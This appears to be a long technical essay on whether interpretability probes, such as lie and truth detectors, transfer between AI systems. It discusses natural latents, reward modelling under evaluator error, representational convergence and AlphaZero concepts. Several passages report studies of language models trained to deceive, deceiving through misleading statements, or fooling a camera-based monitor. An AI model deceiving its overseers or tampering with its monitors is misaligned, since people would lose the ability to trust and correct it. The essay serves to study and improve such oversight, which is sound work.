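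The new probe's training data changed mainly by adding yes-or-no questions where the prompt orders the model to answer incorrectly, so that the obedient answer is false. Von Klinski and colleagues acknowledge that the probe's perfect score on obedience is unsurprising, because they designed the training data to separate obedience from truth. The persona result is better evidence, since the training data contained no flat-earthers. Still, they expect more correlates to remain. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly when truth conflicted with obedience, with the likelihood of the answer or with a persona's private belief, but reached only 17% when both answers came under the same persona prompt. None of those three correlates seems to explain the low score.

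*Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026) found that a correctness probe can track another correlate, the model's own opinion of its answer. Lu had four models, with up to 14 billion parameters, answer questions about mathematics and film actors, then asked each model whether it believed its answer was correct. Opinion and correctness conflict when the model confidently rejects a correct answer or confidently endorses a wrong one. Using only correctness labels, Lu computed a direction from the average wrong answer to the average correct answer in one subject and applied it to these conflicting cases in the other. In all eight combinations of model and subject, the direction tended to follow the model's opinion, ranking endorsed wrong answers above rejected correct ones with an AUROC between 57% and 87%.

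Lu then used both sets of labels to separate a direction for correctness from a direction for the model's opinion. The opinion direction transferred to the other subject every time, with an AUROC between 57% and 93%. The correctness direction ranked correct answers higher only 17% to 44% of the time, which is below chance in every case. The test used deliberately selected conflicts, so it doesn't show how often a probe would fail on ordinary answers, but it does show that a probe can transfer well because a correlate of its intended concept does. The experiment moved probes between subjects rather than between models, but the same caution seems to apply to successful transfers between models.

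Even a perfect truth probe could miss deception. *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) found that some openly released models can reliably deceive with statements that are misleading but not false. Deception also may not be a single target. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compared probes for different types of deception, such as evasion and forgery, and found that the probe made for a given type was among the three best at detecting it in only 8 of 16 cases. The paper suggests that the probes partly detect a general signal of deceptive intent.

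### When the labels can't tell two concepts apart

The closest real counterpart to the vault is an experiment in *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026). A prompt gives a language model a secret bit, 0 or 1, and then an ally or a rival asks for it. Jayabahu rewarded Gemma-2-9B for telling allies the true bit and rivals the opposite, until it answered every rival falsely in the evaluation. Jayabahu then trained a truth probe on the conversations with allies. In those conversations, the true bit and the answer the model is supposed to give are always the same, as c and o were in the first fit, which Jayabahu calls perfect aliasing.

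When tested on rivals at the model's final layer, the probe had an average AUROC of 0.6% over three training runs. A second probe, trained on conversations with both allies and rivals, reached 100% on the same activations, so the activations still contained the truth. The first probe was following something closer to the answer the model was supposed to give. Someone who saw only the first probe's score might think the model had learned to hide the truth or had stopped representing it. The second probe had about twice as many training examples, so separating the two labels may not account for the whole improvement. The second probe may also have relied on a stored copy of the prompt, which included the bit explicitly.

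The labels alone didn't determine which concept the probe would track. In two other models that had learned to give rivals the same answer every time, probes trained only on allies still tracked the truth, with AUROCs of 81.5% and 96.9%. Even in the models where the probe failed at the final layer, probes trained the same way often worked perfectly at earlier layers. Salience may explain this, since the layers near the output prepare the answer, but Jayabahu did not test that explanation.

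A further experiment shows that ordinary validation can miss large differences between probes. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B various instructions to deceive rivals. For one instruction, he compared a probe trained on that instruction's ally conversations with a probe trained under a different instruction. Both classified every held-out ally conversation correctly, but on the same set of conversations with rivals, one had an AUROC of 8% and the other 98.6%.

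### Was the source's concept ambiguous all along?

One could object that calling the result an error assumes too much. The transferred probe is wrong about the faked diamond only if the source's feature meant "a diamond is there" rather than "the camera shows a diamond". But the source had only one feature, and the two readings never differed in its data before the tampering. Perhaps nothing determined which one the feature meant. If so, scoring the fake at 0.9 is one permissible way to extend an incompletely defined concept.

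The objection is correct about the fitting data. In Jayabahu's game, the true answer for a rival is always the opposite of the prescribed one, so a probe's two AUROCs must sum to 100%. A truth probe with an AUROC of 0.6% is also a probe for the prescribed answer with an AUROC of 99.4%. It has the same weights and scores under either name, and further study of the ally conversations could not show which name is right.

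Requiring a probe's scores to be logically consistent doesn't determine which concept it measures. Levinstein and Herrmann examined a method that trains a probe without labels, mainly by requiring the probabilities of a statement and its negation to add up to one. They point out that the probabilities of "true and commonly believed" and its negation, "false or not commonly believed", also add up to one. In their test, the probes' accuracy was between 50% and 57%, and they mostly learned to recognise which sentences contained a negation.

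However, a concept can be ambiguous on the fitting data without being ambiguous everywhere. The source's feature is 1 when it is shown a fake, and it would have been 1 even before anyone tested it. If a feature's meaning depends on how it responds to new cases, then the source's concept was always the image. In that case, the map that included the tampering cases translated the concept perfectly, and the engineers chose a source that didn't have the concept they wanted. The probe is then faithful to the source but useless for guarding the vault. It should be judged by what the engineers intended, and they didn't intend to count a photograph as a diamond.

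Another reply is that how a model uses its representations could settle what they mean. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose four conditions for an internal representation to count as something like a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity across subjects, and use by the model. Their earlier paper illustrates why use matters. If your uncle is always wrong about the stock market, you can make excellent forecasts by reversing his. Your forecasts depend entirely on his opinions, but they aren't his opinions, and he doesn't act on them. Similarly, a probe can extract the truth from a model's representations without finding anything the model believes or acts on.

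The evidence on use so far complicates this reply. Jayabahu added the directions of his probes to the activations of a Gemma-2-9B that had only been told to deceive rivals, and measured how often it answered truthfully when the secret bit was 1. At the layer tested, the direction from the more accurate truth probe moved that rate only between 37% and 52%, while the direction from the ally-only probe moved it between 16% and 93%. This is weak evidence about how the model uses the truth, because adding the same direction every time may have favoured the answer 1. Sadeghi and Becker compared many directions for truthfulness and sentiment in three models, allowing each the same side effect on unrelated text. In all six combinations of model and concept, the direction that detected the concept best was not the one that changed the model's behaviour most. The best direction by accuracy can therefore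 differ from the best direction by use, and someone still has to decide which condition matters more.

The objection is strongest where the engineers themselves haven't settled what they mean by the concept. Suppose a model playing a flat-earther states that the Earth is flat. Von Klinski and colleagues count this as a lie because it contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant. Their reason is practical, since a user receives the same false information whatever the model's internal reason for producing it. A probe that followed the flat-earther's beliefs instead would measure something different, which might be the right thing to measure for some purposes. Carbon-14 diamonds raise the same difficulty, as does the statement that France is hexagonal, one of Levinstein and Herrmann's examples of a sentence nobody can label cleanly. In such cases, the engineers have to decide what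 the concept should cover. If they don't, the fitted map will still produce an output, but it may depend only on which of the target's features is larger.

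## When is a concept guaranteed to have a counterpart in another system?

Before reusing a probe, engineers would like to know that the target has the concept the probe is meant to detect, but accurate predictions don't establish this. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine argued that two theories can agree about every possible observation and still use radically different concepts to explain it. Suppose the vault has a scale under the diamond as well as a camera. One model has a variable for whether the diamond is there and uses it to predict the readings of both instruments, while another has no such variable and predicts the scale's reading directly from the camera's. If the two models always make the same predictions, no reading from either instrument can show which model is right.

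Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, start from Quine's problem but point out that people end up with similar concepts in practice. A baby can learn a new word from a handful of examples, so it must already have narrowed down what the word could mean. They also cite signs of convergence between neural networks. They ask what would guarantee such convergence.

### Natural latents

A latent variable is a variable in a model that nobody observes directly, such as the bias of a die. In Wentworth and Lorell's setting, two agents, Alice and Bob, have models with latent variables Λ_A and Λ_B. Both models are assumed to assign the same probability to every combination of values of two observable parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. This assumption is called agreement on observables.

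The other assumption is mediation, which means that each agent's latent variable fully explains the relationship between X₁ and X₂. Given the latent variable, the two are independent:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ)

Rolls of a die with an unknown bias carry information about one another, because many sixes so far are evidence that more sixes will come. Once you know the bias, the earlier rolls don't help you predict the later ones any better, so the bias mediates between them.

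A latent variable Λ is redundant if X₁ and X₂ each determine it on their own, so that Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂. For example, a bicycle's colour is redundant across small patches of a photograph of the bicycle, because any patch shows the colour. A natural latent is a latent variable that satisfies both mediation and redundancy.

Wentworth and Lorell prove that, under the two assumptions, Alice can guarantee that Λ_A is a function of Λ_B if and only if Λ_A is a natural latent. The guarantee holds for every latent variable Bob might use that mediates between X₁ and X₂.

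Naturalness is enough because if Λ_A is natural, Λ_B determines its value. Suppose instead that for some value of Λ_B, Λ_A could be either 0 or 1. X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ_B, so X₁ would sometimes have a value that implies Λ_A = 0 while X₂ has a value that implies Λ_A = 1. This can't happen, because redundancy means that X₁ and X₂ always imply the same value of Λ_A.

Naturalness is also necessary, because Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent variable. X₁ mediates between X₁ and X₂, since knowing X₁ leaves nothing about it uncertain. For Λ_A to be a function of Bob's latent variable in this case, X₁ must determine Λ_A. Bob could equally use X₂, so X₂ must determine Λ_A too. Together, these two requirements are the redundancy condition. When both agents use natural latents, each latent determines the other, so they contain the same information.

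Temperature is Wentworth and Lorell's standard example. In a gas at equilibrium, every chunk containing many molecules gives nearly the same precise estimate of the temperature. Because the molecules move chaotically, the detailed states of two well-separated chunks are approximately independent once you know the temperature. An agent might describe the gas in unfamiliar terms, but if its variables explain how the chunks are related, they must approximately determine the temperature.

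The theorem still holds, with bounded error, when the conditions are only approximately true. In the paper's worked example, Carol has a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. She flips it 1,000 times and records the median, which shows whether heads or tails came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The bias mediates exactly between the two batches. The median is nearly redundant, since both batches almost always have the same one. On average, the second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first median, compared with one bit for a fair coin toss. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from coins with a bias close to one half.

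The general bound is the mediation error plus twice the redundancy error. Here that is 0 + 2 × 0.058, so knowing the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the median. A direct calculation gives about 0.04 bits. The reverse doesn't hold, because you can't tell from the median whether a coin lands heads 60% or 90% of the time.

Natural latents don't always exist. An exact one exists only if X₁ and X₂ both reveal some quantity with certainty and are otherwise unrelated. *Condensation* introduces another theory of concepts, Sam Eisenstat's, to a wider audience. According to *A Summary of Condensation*, the theory also gives conditions under which two agents will or won't use the same latent variables.

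### Where reuse departs from the theorem

The target system is often more capable than the source and makes better predictions, so the two disagree about some observables. But they need to agree only about the chosen X₁ and X₂, and two systems might agree about a container of gas while disagreeing about much else.

A concept in one system may have no counterpart in another even if the two systems' predictions nearly agree. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2024) gives a counterexample with a channel that carries a million bits. Alice is almost certain that the output copies the input, while Bob is almost certain that the output is unrelated noise. Each gives the other's view a probability of about 2⁻⁵⁰, or one in a thousand trillion. Alice's natural latent is the million-bit message, while Bob's is empty because his model has almost no relationship to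 explain. Both latents satisfy the conditions to within about a billionth of a bit. The latents differ by a million bits, even though the Kullback–Leibler divergence between Alice's and Bob's predictions, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, is only about 50 bits.

In the comments, one reader doubted that this is a flaw, since a short paper reporting a decisive experiment can reasonably lead neuroscientists to replace one theory of the brain, and its concepts, with another. This seems right as an account of learning, but it makes reuse harder. If the target has learned something decisive since the source was trained, it may have reorganised its concepts for good reasons, and the old probe would still measure the old ones.

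Wentworth and Lorell found a partial fix, which is to construct a particular natural latent by resampling each observable from its distribution given the others. In the channel example, the two agents' latents still differ by about a million bits, but the agents agree to within about 100 bits on what each value implies about the observables. They later proved a version for other cases, but they call it mediocre because its bound loosens as the number of observables grows. Their result in *A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution* concerns a single concept that applies to several kinds of data, such as redness in markers and in cars. If a latent stays natural over a mixture of these kinds whatever their proportions, it is also approximately natural within each kind.

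Redundancy is a more serious difficulty for probes used to protect something valuable. Suppose the diamond is in the vault half the time, and the camera and the scale are each wrong 1% of the time, independently. Each instrument then leaves about 0.08 bits of uncertainty about whether the diamond is there. Since the errors are independent, the diamond's presence mediates exactly between the two readings, so it is an approximate natural latent. Any mediating latent in the target must therefore determine the diamond's presence to within 0.16 bits.

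However, a target whose only latent variable is the camera's picture also meets this condition, by the same argument that let Bob use X₁ as his latent. Such a target can't distinguish the diamond from an image of it, so a probe on it would be wrong about every fake. The theorem allows this because it bounds only the average uncertainty, which can be small even if the uncertainty is large in rare cases, such as the fakes the engineers built the probe to catch.

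Many properties that people care about are much less redundant than this. For instance, a false sentence X₁ doesn't determine whether the speaker was lying, so lying is not a natural latent, whatever X₂ contains.

The guarantee also depends on which part of the target counts as its latent variable. For a language model, X₁ could be the first half of a document and X₂ the second. The first half affects the model's predictions about the second only through the activations the model has already computed, so together those activations mediate between the two halves in the model's own distribution. But a linear probe usually reads only one activation, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that a concept is available there.

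Even if the counterpart exists, computing it may be impractical. Suppose Alice's latent is a pair of large prime numbers and Bob's is their product. Each determines the other, but nobody knows an efficient way for an ordinary computer to factor the product. The theorem guarantees that some function maps one latent to the other, but stitching looks only for an affine function. Engineers also have to find the counterpart. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that the agents would still have to work hard to discover which words refer to natural latents, and over which parts of the world.

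### When richer features cover the human's

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, study a problem closer to reward modelling. They ask when engineers can learn what a human values by using an AI's concepts in place of the human's own. The problem arises because evaluators make mistakes. In an early experiment they cite, people watching videos of a simulated robot hand sometimes rewarded it for grasping a ball when the hand was only in front of the ball. If developers had known what the evaluators believed, they could have credited the reward to grasping.

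A trajectory ξ is the full sequence of states and actions in an episode. The human's ontology is a function λ, where λ(ξ) lists how strongly each feature the human cares about is present in ξ. The reward weights R list how much the human values each feature, so the true return is

G(ξ) = R·λ(ξ)

The human sees only an observation o, such as a video, and forms beliefs ε(o) about how strongly each feature is present. The human's feedback is R·ε(o).

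Now take a richer set of features, with strengths λ̂(ξ), and let ε̂(o) express the human's beliefs in terms of those features. The richer model covers the human's if, for every set of weights R the human might have, some weights R̂ satisfy

R̂·λ̂(ξ) = R·λ(ξ) for every trajectory, and R̂·ε̂(o) = R·ε(o) for every observation.

Lang and Forré prove that this holds whenever there is a linear ontology translation compatible with the human's beliefs. This is a single matrix Ψ that converts the richer features into the human's, both for what happened and for what the human believes:

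Ψλ̂(ξ) = λ(ξ) and Ψε̂(o) = ε(o)

The weights R̂ = ΨᵀR then give the right return and the right feedback, because (ΨᵀR)·λ̂(ξ) = R·Ψλ̂(ξ) = R·λ(ξ), and the same holds for ε̂. If the human could have any weights, the converse is also true, so coverage implies that such a matrix exists.

Engineers see only the feedback, and several sets of weights may reproduce it. Coverage guarantees that at least one of them also gives the true return. To ensure that the others do too, Lang and Forré require the richer model to be complete, which means that any permitted weights that produce zero feedback on every observation also produce zero return on every trajectory. If two sets of weights fit the feedback, their difference produces zero feedback, so by completeness both give the same return. Since at least one set gives the true return, engineers can use any set that fits the feedback, without finding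 Ψ.

The vault example shows why both requirements matter. Suppose the target's features are whether the diamond is there and whether the camera shows it, this time on the same scale, and the human values only the diamond.

| Recording | What happened (diamond, image) | What the human believes | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond there | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 1 |
| No diamond | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 |
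| Fake that fools the human | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | 1 |
| Fake that the human spots | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 0 |

Fitting the feedback in the first three rows to what happened gives the weights (0, 1), which reward the image. Fitting it to what the human believes allows any weights that add up to 1, so the model isn't complete. With the fourth row added, only the weights (1, 0) fit the beliefs. These weights give both fakes, including the one that fooled the human, a score of 0 when applied to what really happened. The human has to detect some fakes, but not all of them. Lang and Forré make the same point with the example of a programmer who misses a security flaw in one block of code but notices one in another.

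Their symmetry example shows how a richer set of features can help and what drawbacks it has. A hand and a button each occupy one cell of a two-by-two grid, which allows 16 arrangements. In each of three steps, the hand either moves or presses, and the human values a press only when the hand is on the button. The human watches from below and sees which column each object is in, but not which row.

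The human doesn't care whether the grid is rotated or reflected, so the human's features distinguish only three kinds of arrangement: the hand and button share a cell, are side by side, or are diagonally opposite. The engineers can use all 16 arrangements as features without knowing these three kinds. They assume that only presses earn reward and that rotating or reflecting an arrangement doesn't change its reward. This richer model covers the human's and is complete, so the feedback determines the return.

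If the engineers drop the symmetry assumption, the richer model still covers the human's but is no longer complete. They could add a reward of +1 for pressing in one arrangement and −1 for pressing in its top-to-bottom mirror image. The two arrangements look the same from below, and the human considers them equally likely, so the feedback wouldn't change. But a system trained on this reward could learn to prefer one arrangement for no good reason.

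A split concept causes the same problem. If the target has separate features for diamonds made of carbon-12 and carbon-14, a linear translation can add them together, so coverage holds. But if the human has judged only carbon-12 diamonds, the feedback doesn't determine the weight on carbon-14. The engineers can assume both kinds are equally valuable, which is a value judgement. A merged concept, or one that is a messy function of the target's features, has no linear translation.

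To apply the theory, Lang and Forré propose using the activations of a capable AI model as the richer features. Engineers would train a linear reward probe on activations that represent what the human believes, then apply it to activations that represent what happened. This transfers a reward probe from one system to another. To represent the human's beliefs, the engineers could show the model only what the human saw, prompt it to think like a human evaluator, or use an earlier version of it that might have blind spots similar to the human's. Lang and Forré describe this step as the most speculative part of the proposal. It is unclear, for instance, whether a prompt that changes a model's answers also changes its internal representations in the right way.

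The theorem also requires an exact translation, and Lang and Forré leave an approximate version to future work. Sadeghi and Becker's affine maps left more than half of the variance unexplained, which suggests that an exact translation is a demanding assumption, although those maps connected two AI models rather than an AI and a human.

### Will most concepts translate?

The natural abstraction hypothesis is roughly the claim that different minds in the same environment tend to arrive at the same concepts. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem gives some reason to expect this. A natural latent contains no more information than any other variable that mediates between the same observables, so a system that can pass on only limited information has an incentive to represent it.

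Wentworth (2024), in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, expects most human concepts to have faithful and reasonably short translations into a powerful AI's concepts. He thinks Eliezer Yudkowsky, by contrast, mostly expects AIs to have alien concepts, at least where it matters. Wentworth gives this view a probability of perhaps 10% to 20%. He quotes a list of dangers in which Yudkowsky wrote that AI "is utterly alien on a staggering scale".

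In a more qualified reply to Wentworth's post, Yudkowsky expected an AI's ontology to have "some noticeable alignments to human ontology" in the parts that predict the natural world, and wouldn't be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons there. He expected less agreement about actions and what they make possible, and the least about reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend on the mind that uses them. His example is "easy to understand", which depends on who is trying to understand. He considers both human values and corrigibility (an AI's willingness to let people correct it) heavily reflective.

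Another commenter answered that predicting people also requires knowing what goes on inside them, so an AI that predicts people well should represent their values, just as someone predicting students' mistakes in a maths problem benefits from knowing the right answer. A third objected that what people pursue often differs from what they say they value, and the second commenter replied that a good predictor would represent both. If so, the AI would split the concept of human values into at least two, and an engineer would have to decide which one a probe should read.

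If Wentworth is right, most failures of transferred probes come from differences in coordinates between systems, and better maps should repair them. If Yudkowsky is right, probes for physical facts should transfer well, but probes for helpfulness or consent should fail more often, even with good maps. Wentworth writes that if natural abstraction failed badly, interpretability could offer at best weak correlations that wouldn't generalise. In that case, most transferred probes would track proxies correlated with the intended concepts.

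Current results are too few to decide between them. Lee and Kondor's jailbreaking probe transferred much worse than their sentiment probe. This loosely fits Yudkowsky's pattern, since what counts as a jailbreak depends partly on the model's own rules. But a poor map could produce the same difference. The most extreme version of his view seems unlikely for language models because, as one commenter pointed out, an AI whose concepts had nothing in common with ours couldn't learn any science from our books.

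A system with alien concepts might still be reliable. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues that an AI with alien motivations could behave reliably enough in practice, even outside its training data, though its author shares Yudkowsky's alarm at having to depend on that. Similarly, a probe that reads an unfamiliar concept could give the right answer wherever engineers use it, but they would need evidence from those situations that it does.

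Wentworth and Yudkowsky disagree less about whether training can direct a system at a particular concept. Yudkowsky doubts that machine learning can do this reliably, even when a short translation exists. He suspected that more of their disagreement was about this, but Wentworth replied that he doesn't expect machine learning to do it reliably either. Fitting a translation map has a similar problem. For example, the first map in the vault example relied mostly on the camera.

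## Do trained systems form concepts that others lack?

Wentworth and Yudkowsky were mainly predicting what more powerful AIs will be like, but researchers can already compare the concepts of existing systems. Much of the evidence suggests that separately trained networks represent things in similar ways, as Wentworth would expect.

### The case for convergence

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks trained on different data for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. On this view, images and sentences are both partial records of the same events, so a network that models either well also models the events.

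The researchers compared two networks by checking whether the same inputs had similar activations in both. For each input, they listed the k inputs with the most similar activations in each network and calculated the share that appeared on both lists. The mutual nearest-neighbour score is the average of this share across inputs. It runs from 0 to 1, and rotating a network's activations doesn't change it.

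Among 78 vision models, those that did well on a broad set of visual tasks had more similar representations than those that did badly. In a second test, vision models received pictures from Wikipedia and language models received the captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more closely the captions it represented as similar matched the pictures that the vision models represented as similar. In earlier work, a single linear projection from a vision model to a language model was enough for the language model to describe images.

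Huh and colleagues suggest that few representations are good enough for many tasks at once, that larger networks are more likely to find the best one, and that training favours simple solutions. They also prove convergence for an idealised world, using networks that learn to recognise which observations tend to occur close together. The dot product of two activations then approaches, up to a constant,

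K(a, b) = log [P(a | b) / P(a)]

If seeing b raises the probability of a from 1% to 10%, K is log 10, or about 2.3. Suppose every event produces exactly one image and one sentence, and no two events share an image or a sentence. The probabilities are then the same for images as for sentences, so both networks learn the same K. Like the theorem about natural latents, this result attributes shared concepts to the structure of the world, but it requires both networks to have the same information. A network that sees only the camera in the vault and one that sees only the scale don't have the same information, because a faked image changes the camera's reading but not the scale's. Huh and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and found that longer, more detailed captions brought language models closer to vision models. They also expect that systems built for a single narrow purpose may not converge.

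The highest similarity score between language and vision models was only 0.16. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) repeated the comparison with 1,024 image–caption pairs and k = 10. In that setup, a score of 0.16 means that the two networks share, on average, 1.6 of an input's 10 nearest neighbours. Unrelated networks would score about 0.01. The agreement is far above chance, but most neighbours differ. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap is noise or a real difference.

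### What the critics dispute

Gröger and colleagues showed that the size of a network can inflate similarity scores. One popular score, linear centred kernel alignment (CKA), is

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where X and Y hold the two networks' activations, with one row per input and the average of each column subtracted, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. If activations have thousands of coordinates and there are only a thousand inputs, even unrelated networks agree somewhat by accident. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the highest score, which favours deeper networks because they get more attempts.

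To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled which caption went with which image and recalculated the final score, repeating the search for the best pair of layers each time. They set a threshold τ that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceeded, and rescaled the real score s to (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or to zero if s was below τ. For example, a raw score of 0.5 with a threshold of 0.4 becomes 0.17.

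The correction lowered the correlation between a language model's ability and its CKA with vision models from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation between ability and nearest-neighbour scores stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks are becoming more similar in which inputs they place near each other, but that there is little evidence that their overall geometry is converging. They regard this as refining the Platonic hypothesis rather than refuting it.

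Others dispute how to interpret this contrast. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, show that calibrating a maximum over layers can itself remove the global trend, so they consider global convergence an open question. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that the scores Gröger and colleagues compared differ in more than scale, because some compare the identities of neighbours while others compare distances. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "already overwhelming" but finds no consensus on what the networks are converging to.

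*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) makes the more philosophical criticism that some of the measured agreement may come from spurious correlations. Shuffling controls for chance agreement, but it can't detect a shortcut that both networks have learned. Two networks that recognise cows by the grass behind them would have closely matching neighbours even though neither had the concept of a cow.

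### Similar geometry can hide a missing concept

Even a nearly perfect similarity score doesn't show that two systems share every concept. Suppose the source has 100 independent features of equal size, and the target has the same 100 plus one more of the same size that is independent of them. With enough inputs, their CKA is √(100/101), or about 0.995. A probe for the extra feature would work perfectly on the target, but no probe on the source could do better than guessing.

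Rare concepts are even easier to miss. If one input in 10,000 involves tampering with a camera, a sample of 1,024 inputs has only about a 10% chance of containing any tampering. Comparing two networks on that sample therefore provides almost no evidence about whether both can represent tampering, even though this is the kind of case engineers most want a probe to catch.

A low similarity score can also be misleading. Suppose one network stores two features as (x, y) and another stores them as (x, 10y). An input with feature values (0, 0) is closer to (0, 0.5) than to (1, 0) in the first network, but closer to (1, 0) in the second. Its nearest neighbour changes even though a linear map converts one network's activations exactly into the other's. Similarity scores therefore support a general expectation that many concepts are shared, but engineers who want to reuse a probe have to look for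 the specific concept it detects.

### When is a concept new?

Researchers who report a new concept may mean that people have no name for it. A concept can lack a name and still be easy to express. For example, chess players use the word "fork" for a piece attacking two others at once. Before anyone coined the word, a player who understood attacks could have defined a fork in a sentence.

They may instead mean that a smaller or less trained model lacks the feature. A weak chess program might have nothing in its activations that corresponds to a fork. But if it represents which pieces attack which, engineers can compute forks from that.

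The strongest claim is that no short function of the other system's features reproduces the new concept. Exhaustive computer searches have established which chess positions with very few pieces are won, but for some of these endings nobody knows a short rule, in the terms players use, that separates the wins from the draws. These endings are examples of ontology mismatch in the strict sense. Every chess concept is a function of the positions of the pieces, which both players can see, so the only question is how long that function is. A language model's activation may no longer contain the relevant information, in which case no function of it can reproduce the concept.

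### AlphaZero and the grandmasters

AlphaZero, a chess program from DeepMind, reached a superhuman level by playing against itself. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found that many human chess concepts can be predicted accurately from its activations, although it never saw a human game. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that people don't have.

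AlphaZero chooses a move by searching through possible continuations. Schut and colleagues took the continuation it preferred from a position and compared it with inferior ones from the same search. They then looked for a direction v in the activations that was more strongly present along the preferred line:

minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ at every step t

Here z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the activations after t moves of the preferred and inferior lines, respectively, and ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of v's entries. Minimising this sum leaves most entries at zero. The zero vector also satisfies these inequalities, so a margin is needed to exclude it. If a plan works by avoiding something, such as losing a piece, the inequality is reversed. The researchers favoured advanced concepts by using positions where two late versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, disagreed about the best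 move.

This produced many candidate directions, which the researchers filtered in two ways:

- **Teachability.** They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating a concept. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. It improved more than when they trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.
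- **Novelty.** They passed grandmasters' games and AlphaZero's own games through AlphaZero's network and found the main directions in each set of activations. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's directions reconstructed it better than the same number of directions from human games, whatever that number was. This removed another 27.1% of the remainder.

Together, the filters left 17 or 18 of every 1,000 candidates. The teachability results suggest that the lessons taught something useful, but perhaps not only the concept, because they also improved the student's choices in random positions more than random lessons did.

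Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn 13 of the concepts. Each was assigned a different set of three or four but was not told what the concepts were. They solved about four puzzles per concept, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then solved new puzzles.

| Grandmaster | Before studying the solutions | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
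| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Scores rose on eight concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two, for an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, but if the 13 concepts are the sample, these counts imply at least 0.32. An improvement still seems likely, but the evidence is weaker than the reported figure suggests. The grandmasters also had no comparison lesson on unrelated positions. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the solutions may simply have prompted the grandmasters to look for stranger moves, and present the study as a proof of concept.

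One puzzle illustrates what the grandmasters were learning. The grandmaster moved a bishop directly to a sensible square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move near Black's king, then retreated it to the same square. The pawn move weakens the king's position just enough for White to sacrifice the queen several moves later and come out ahead. Without the pawn move, the sacrifice loses. Provoking a weakness and sacrificing a queen are both familiar ideas, but the grandmaster who studied this concept called part of AlphaZero's play in a second puzzle "not natural".

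Schut and colleagues' study is good evidence that AlphaZero uses concepts that people haven't named. It also shows that an earlier version of the network, which was less trained but no smaller, played as if it lacked them. The study gives little support to the claim that the concepts can't be expressed briefly in human terms. It describes many of them as unusual combinations of known ideas, and it found links between the directions that represent them and human-labelled concepts such as space. If grandmasters did learn the new concepts from about four worked examples, those concepts were probably close to ones they already had.

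The novelty test doesn't settle whether AlphaZero has concepts that humans lack, because it analyzes human games with AlphaZero's network. It shows that a direction is less prominent in the positions grandmasters reach, but not that grandmasters can't think of the concept. The teachability filter would also have removed any concept too foreign for the student to learn, so the study was unlikely to find the strictest kind of mismatch even if AlphaZero has many examples of it.

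### Searching two language models for differences

A crosscoder offers a more direct comparison between two models. It is a sparse autoencoder that works on both models at once, with a single list of features. Each feature has one strength for a given piece of text but two directions, dᴬ in model A and dᴮ in model B. Training adjusts the directions so that a small number of active features reconstructs both models' activations. To see whether feature i belongs mainly to model A, researchers compare the lengths of its directions:

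Rᵢ = ‖dᵢᴬ‖ / (‖dᵢᴬ‖ + ‖dᵢᴮ‖)

A value of 0.5 means the feature is equally large in both models, and a value of 1 means it appears only in A.

Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, made the first such comparison between models with different architectures. They trained crosscoders with 131,072 features on 100 million pairs of activations from the middle layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, from the Chinese company Alibaba. In a standard crosscoder, almost no feature is strictly exclusive to one model, because training favours features that help reconstruct both models' activations. Even among the 500 features most biased towards Llama, the average R was 0.89, so a feature's direction in Qwen was typically about an eighth as long as its direction in Llama.

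The researchers therefore designed a version that reserves 5% of the features for each model, 6,554 for Llama and 6,554 for Qwen, and forces the other model's direction for those features to be exactly zero. They chose this quota before training, so it does not measure how many concepts each model has that the other lacks. If only 1,000 of Qwen's features had no counterpart in Llama, the other 5,554 slots reserved for Qwen would have to hold something else or stay empty.

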